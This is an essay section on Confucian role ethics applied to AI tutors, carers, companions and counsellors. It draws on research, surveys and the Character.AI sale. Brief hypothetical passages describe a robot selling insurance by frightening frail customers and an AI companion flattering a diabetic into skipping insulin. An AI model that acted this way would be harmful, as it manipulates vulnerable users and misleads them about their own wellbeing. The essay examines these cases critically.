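An essay in Asia Times argues that East Asia will cope with the end of work better than the West. It draws on the American futurist Lawrence Taub, who thought a spiritual age would follow the present age of workers. The essay argues that once work becomes optional, people will have to ask what their lives are for. In its account, Westerners have looked to their jobs for an answer, while in Confucian East Asia the question "was never fully outsourced to the workplace". Confucians sought purpose in self-cultivation and harmony. The essay also predicts that they will want AI to serve the long-term flourishing of the whole, while Westerners will ask how to protect individual freedom from it.

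The essay undermines its own case by attributing East Asia's success to its devotion to work, because the people who work hardest may not be the ones who will miss it least. William Kelly, an expert on Taub whom the essay cites, thinks East Asia will face the same spiritual void as the West. The essay responds by citing China's lead in 57 of 64 critical technologies, but that lead doesn't show that people there will live well after machines take over the work.

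The Confucian emphasis on roles could make job loss easier or harder to bear. Helen has other roles to turn to, which should help. But Kim says Confucian culture regards fulfilling one's roles in society as the highest value a person can achieve. Someone brought up to believe that may suffer more than others when their occupation disappears.

Retirement offers a way to test the argument, since people with good pensions already have an income without work. Researchers could follow men in Seoul and Hamburg, matched for health, income and family, through their first two years of retirement. If the argument is right, the men in Seoul should adjust more easily.

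China's recent responses to AI do not follow a single Confucian pattern. Yang and colleagues look to contracts, and discuss Hobbes and Goethe to work out what those contracts should be. Zhou, in *As AI replaces workers, China could consider universal basic income*, notes that officials have rejected proposals to give households cash, even when many families clearly needed help. Neither example is decisive, but both make it harder to use a country's classical texts to predict what its government will do.

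China also inherited Legalism, a rival school whose thinkers advised rulers to rely on strict laws, rewards and punishments rather than on anyone's virtue. Emperors often honoured Confucius while governing partly by Legalist methods. Dellios and Ferguson see a similar division in the uses of AI. They think AI "with Legalist characteristics" is gaining ground as a means of social engineering, citing China's surveillance technologies as an example. They would prefer a Confucian AI counsellor that advises governments and draws on the *Analects*' emphasis on relationships and education.

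After the day centre closes, a Legalist system might give Helen's neighbours a discount for staying off the streets and take it away from anyone who organised a protest. A Confucian counsellor would tell the mayor that the closure was a mistake. The Confucian approach is clearly better, but a town with a Confucian heritage could adopt either one.

Dellios and Ferguson also hope that such a counsellor could prevent authoritarian governments from capturing AI. This is doubtful, because the counsellor only gives advice. The Duke of Qi could not make Yanzi agree with him the way Ju did, but a mayor who dislikes his counsellor's advice can have it retrained until it agrees with him. Helen would then need a court that could order the mayor to answer her.

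## AI systems in social roles

An AI counsellor hardly holds a minister's role, even if it gives better advice than the minister Yanzi did, when a mayor can retrain it until it agrees with him. A similar doubt applies to machines that teach children, look after old people or keep them company.

On Ames and Rosemont's account, two people live a role relationship together, and it changes both of them. A teacher who has taught the same girl for three years has become the teacher she is partly because of that girl. A tutoring program may explain fractions better than the teacher does, but if nothing the girl does matters to the program, it has performed a teacher's task without being her teacher.

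### Robots with duties

Some researchers think that robots should have roles anyway. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, argue that engineers should build robots that help people grow in virtue as well as get their work done. They draw on three principles from the philosopher JeeLoo Liu:

1. A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not impose on people what they would most dislike if it has other options.
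3. It must help people to improve morally, unless that breaks the first two principles, and must refuse to help with projects that bring out the worst in them.

Because the assigned role comes first, the robot's conduct depends heavily on who assigns it. Suppose an insurance company gives a robot the role of selling policies to frail customers, and the robot sells the most policies by frightening them. The third principle requires the robot to refuse immoral projects, but its wording doesn't make clear whether refusing may override the robot's role.

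A robot that is supposed to be a friend has a further duty, because Confucian friends must remonstrate with each other. Zhu and Williams's group studied how a robot might do this. If someone asks a robot instructor to help with cheating, it can ask whether that would be cheating, or whether a good instructor would do it. In early results, people thought that robots that mentioned their role were better at fulfilling it, which is unsurprising because the robots had just reminded them of the role. The Confucian aim was for people to reflect more on their own conduct. The researchers found no sign of this, though they suspect that their tests did not account for culture, context and time.

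The five traditional relationships do not suit robots well. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, suggest others: owner and owned, adept and novice, supervisor and subordinate, teammates, and friends. Wen, Han and Williams (2022) have since built relational roles into software for robots' moral reasoning. But a companion robot would often have two of these roles at once. Helen's mother, who is losing her sight, might think of the machine that reads to her as a friend. If she also owns it, she can switch it off whenever it remonstrates, whereas a human friend would still think she was wrong even if she ended the friendship.

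A robot carer's role also gives it too little guidance when a patient refuses her medicine. The role requires it both to keep her well and to respect her wishes, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that designers need more fundamental principles to decide between these duties. Human carers face the same conflict, and the patient's right to refuse treatment resolves much of it.

### Tools for human roles

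In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), Daniel Bell and Pei Wang argue that some unequal relationships are morally justified, including the one between people and machines. They avoid the question of whether a machine can be a friend. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, builds on their argument to claim that AI systems should remain tools, with a lower moral standing than people, and that we should judge them by whether they help us meet our duties to each other.

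Bell and Wang argue that governments should support machines that leave people more time for their parents, like the robot carers that Bell welcomes. They would restrict a cute robot that takes over all the care and convinces the parents that it truly cares about them, because the parents come to care more about the robot than about their own children. Similarly, AI teaching is good if it helps students learn, but not if it weakens their personal tie with their teacher.

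Researchers can apply this test without knowing whether a machine has an inner life. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users, most of whom used AI mainly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after its members started using AI again. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

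This is evidence that AI can harm relationships even when it remains a tool. A program that never pretends to care about anyone can still remove people's reasons to ask each other for help. The evidence is not conclusive, because participants knew which group they were in. Also, if giving up AI had no effect, a difference in loneliness at least this large would still appear about three times in a hundred. Loneliness is also only a rough guide to how well people live their roles. A man who asks his sister to help with his tax return may feel less lonely while she has less time for her children.

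Bell and Wang's cute robot is a harder case than they suggest. A robot that drives Helen's mother apart from a daughter who visits does real harm. But an old man whose children never come may have no other company, and taking his robot away to protect his children's role would punish him for their neglect. We should therefore consider how the person receiving care is doing, as well as whether the children are doing their duty. Zhu raises a similar worry about apps that track a partner's location, which suit both caring and controlling partners. Bell has argued elsewhere that role duties need more fundamental moral principles behind them.

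Keeping AI purely a tool also has a drawback. A tool does what its owner wants, so it cannot remonstrate as the robot friend was supposed to. If its owner were a mayor who wanted a more confusing complaints form, Helen would be better off with a machine that objected.

### Whether AI is only a vessel

In *Analects* 2.12, Confucius says that an exemplary person (junzi) "is not a vessel", meaning a utensil made for a particular use. In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) explains why many Confucian scholars regard "Confucian AI" as an oxymoron. If AI is a mechanical means of delivering the appearance of virtue, it is a vessel and therefore not an exemplary person. The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan adds that AI lacks human relationships, in which people develop virtues like ren.

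That AI systems are not exemplary persons is a weak objection to using them in teaching or care, since few human teachers are exemplary persons either. In *Analects* 5.4, Confucius calls his disciple Zigong a vessel, though a precious one used in sacrifices, and Zigong still has a role as his student. Bell and Wang could even welcome the comparison of AI to a vessel, since they want AI to be one.

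The objection is stronger against calling an AI system a friend, but its force depends on what is wrong with being a vessel. It hardly applies if the problem is being useful for only one thing, since AI systems can both write software and discuss a divorce. But if the problem is having no commitments of one's own, this versatility makes the problem worse, because the same model can be a strict tutor for one user and a flatterer for the next, depending on its instructions.

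Seok replies that developers could build systems that learn their duties from particular relationships, instead of treating all users alike. Such a system would be a better carer. If it has learned that Helen's mother hates pity, for example, it will read to her more tactfully. But it could remember everything about her and still have no stake in her wellbeing.

Williams, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Confucian Matador*, criticise language modelling as "fabrication by imitation". Confucius similarly called the "village worthy" the thief of virtue because he seems good to everyone. But imitation alone cannot be the problem, since Confucian children also learn ritual by copying adults. A better test is how a system acts when the good response is unwelcome. If a diabetic asks her AI companion to agree that she can skip her insulin, a system that merely imitates what pleases her will agree, while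 one that keeps to a friend's role will not. Passing this test would make the system a safer companion, though it would not prove that the system cared.

### Rites in place of rights

Tae Wan Kim defended labour rights on Confucian grounds, but he and Alan Strudler propose giving robots role obligations and a part in shared rites instead of rights. According to Seok, they think rights set people and machines against each other, while rites encourage them to work as a team.

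Kim and Strudler rely on Ihara's example of a basketball team. If an engineer recklessly endangers a rescue robot, she lets the project down and anyone on the team may criticise her, but the robot has no special complaint of its own. This reasoning works better for robots than it did for people. The centre whom the guard refused to pass to had a complaint of her own because she had interests apart from the team's. If a robot has no such interests, we lose nothing by denying it a complaint.

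But that is a large assumption. If a future robot could suffer, and hurting it helped the team, Kim and Strudler's model would give it no claim against its teammates. They offer rites as an alternative to robot rights, but whether rites are enough also depends on what the robot can experience.

Kim and Strudler also allow robots to have authority over people, for example in a warehouse where a robot directs the workers competently and for everyone's benefit. The workers should follow its directions and object if its authority becomes illegitimate. A packer who thinks the pace is injuring her needs more than the ability to object, because the robot may reject her objection. Kim and Strudler say that people should return to individual rights where there is no team-like community. A warehouse where a machine sets the pace and can replace anyone who falls behind clearly seems to lack such a community.

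### Standards that fit a role

Role norms can guide AI systems even if the systems do not hold roles in the full Confucian sense. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) sorts what people do for each other in relationships into four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Each relationship requires some of these and excludes others. For example, a boss may give orders to an employee, but not normally the reverse.

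In one example, a user tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot changes the subject and recommends that she look elsewhere for help. This would be a serious fault in an app that screens people for mental illness, but it might be appropriate for a financial adviser or a maths tutor. The tutor is the less convincing case. If a fifteen-year-old said this to her maths teacher, he would make sure that another adult knew. A developer who thinks of a tutor only as someone who explains maths will leave out this part of the role.

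*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, recommends aligning AI with standards that suit its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than with people's preferences, as developers often try to do. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor to write her essay. She would prefer a finished essay, but a tutor's standard is that she should learn to write, so the AI asks what she wants to argue and helps her with the first paragraph. A defender of preferences could reply that she would also prefer this if she thought about her future. That may be right, but whatever she prefers, the standard also protects her classmates, who wrote their own essays, and the teacher who has to mark hers.

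Negotiating the standard would also involve people who know the role from different positions. Pupils might want a tutor that keeps their mistakes private, parents might want regular reports, and teachers might want to know which lessons had failed. The developer would then have to test whether the system kept to the agreed standard when a pupil challenged it.

Earp and colleagues describe human-AI relationships as "layered", because the company that provides the system shapes its interactions with the user. The Confucian list of relationships leaves out this third party. A companion app might have a million subscribers who each pay $10 a month. A good friend would sometimes tell them to spend the evening with other people. If the app gave that advice and 5 per cent of them cancelled as a result, the company would lose $6 million a year. The company therefore has a strong reason to define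 friendship differently, and users cannot easily tell whether it has done so.

Machines also change what people expect of each other. AI systems do not tire, and Earp and colleagues worry that unrealistic expectations will carry over into human relationships. Helen's mother may get used to a machine that answers cheerfully at three in the morning and then find Helen short-tempered by comparison. Part of knowing how to be looked after is noticing when the carer has had enough, and people cannot practise this with a machine that does not tire.

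### Confucianism as four values

Another approach is to treat Confucianism as a set of values and ask a model to express them. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make a language model follow several values at once without retraining it. A program looks for the best general instruction to put before users' requests. It collects the model's answers, uses another model to score how well they express each value, and keeps the best. It then searches for an instruction that makes such answers more likely, and repeats the process.

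The test uses several sets of values. The one labelled "Confucianism" consists of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, while "Modern Liberalism" consists of universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. All eight values come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values.

A role ethicist would notice first that this version of Confucianism has no roles. Suppose a woman asks the model how to deal with a man who drinks too much. The right answer depends on whether she is his daughter, doctor or employee, but none of the four values requires the model to find out. If she is his daughter, an answer that scores well on conformity and security might advise her to keep the peace, even though the *Classic of Family Reverence* calls for her to object.

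Conformity is the worst choice of the four values, since Ju would have scored higher on it than Yanzi. The contrast with liberalism is also too simple. Mencius's alarm for a stranger's child looks like universalism, and the common man whose will nobody can take away has some self-direction. Benevolence fits better, because Schwartz defines it as concern for the people one is close to.

Jiang and colleagues are testing whether their method can balance several values, so the label on each set of values matters little for their purpose. The label would matter if a government or company used the same four values to build a "Confucian" assistant. Such an assistant would suit the censors who "harmonized" the Chinese internet, and its users might believe that Confucius would have approved of it.

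### Companions and reciprocity

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship.

These figures make it unlikely that most companion users have nobody else. Even if all of the 7 per cent without a strong in-person friendship used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would have such a friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey cannot show whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonelier, or something else explains both.

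Almost half of the young Australians surveyed who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. These ratings cover only the young person's side of the relationship, whereas friends in Rosemont's sense take turns helping each other. A boy whose companion comforts him after an argument will never have to comfort it. He may be glad of that on a bad evening, but if he spends most of his time with the companion, he will have less practice at being relied on.

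The survey also suggests how a role-based society could respond. Young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. This is only a correlation, but coaches, teachers and neighbours can fill that role, and they can both listen to a shy sixteen-year-old and introduce her to other people.

### The sale of a companion

Human friends can move away or lose interest, but they cannot be sold as AI companions can. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company reported that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service is to continue, and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under eighteen.

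According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026), state officials objected to the transfer of users' chats, the part of the sale that a friend would have minded most. The character cannot refuse to be sold, warn the user, or keep her secrets from the buyer. A therapist who sells her practice also hands over records, but she has duties of confidentiality and can tell her patients about the sale. An adult who has confided in a character for two years may notice no difference on the day of the sale, though the new owner will be able to change its personality, raise the price of talking to it, or close it.

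A sixteen-year-old user faces a different loss. A relationship she cared about may end because of a clause in a contract, and there is evidence that such changes hurt people. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) cites Harvard Business School research that found users' mental health got worse when the companion app Replika changed its characters' personalities. Still, keeping her messages from the buyer protects her, and there are good reasons to keep minors away from such services. The paper also recounts that a family sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had talked to a chatbot at length.

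Confucian li is useful here because it includes forms for ending relationships as well as starting them. A company could give users notice, time to say goodbye, and a copy of their conversations. However, a bankrupt company has creditors to pay and will probably not put courtesy to its users first. A user with a legal right to delete her messages before the sale does not need to rely on that courtesy.

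### What a machine can owe, be owed or lose

A machine can do what a duty requires, but whoever owes a duty to someone should also make amends for failing in it. If an AI tutor teaches a girl the wrong method for a year, it can produce an apology, but it cannot pay for extra lessons or give up free time to teach her. The school that chose the tutor and the company that built it can do both. For now, then, the duties of a machine's role belong to the people who put it there.

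What people might owe a machine depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it. If nothing can, a nephew who smashes Helen's mother's reading machine wrongs her and not the machine. Pasandi and Pasandi don't want to wait until the question of machine consciousness is settled. They propose that companies assess how a system affects people's relationships before they release or change it, which would have been a sensible precaution for Replika. They also propose giving AI a degree of moral consideration that depends partly on the relationships people form with it. This is riskier, because the companions users are most attached to would have the strongest claim to protection, and a company could use that claim to resist a regulator who wanted to shut one down.

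Social roles work partly because the people in them have something to lose. A careless nurse may lose her job, her reputation and her patients' affection, and she may be ashamed even if nobody finds out. A company can delete an AI system, but no one knows whether deletion would be a loss to the system, and the threat of deletion will not make the system careful unless it has some reason to avoid being deleted. The people responsible for the system, however, can lose money, licences and their reputations.

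Someone who can lose these things should therefore answer for every role that a machine fills. This responsibility is easy to avoid when several parties are involved. If a care machine gives Helen's mother the wrong pills, the town may blame the manufacturer, the manufacturer may blame the company that trained the model, and that company may point out that the town changed the settings. Before the machine gives out any pills, the town should name one official who has to answer Helen, with the authority to stop the machine and to compensate her mother before resolving any dispute with the manufacturer.
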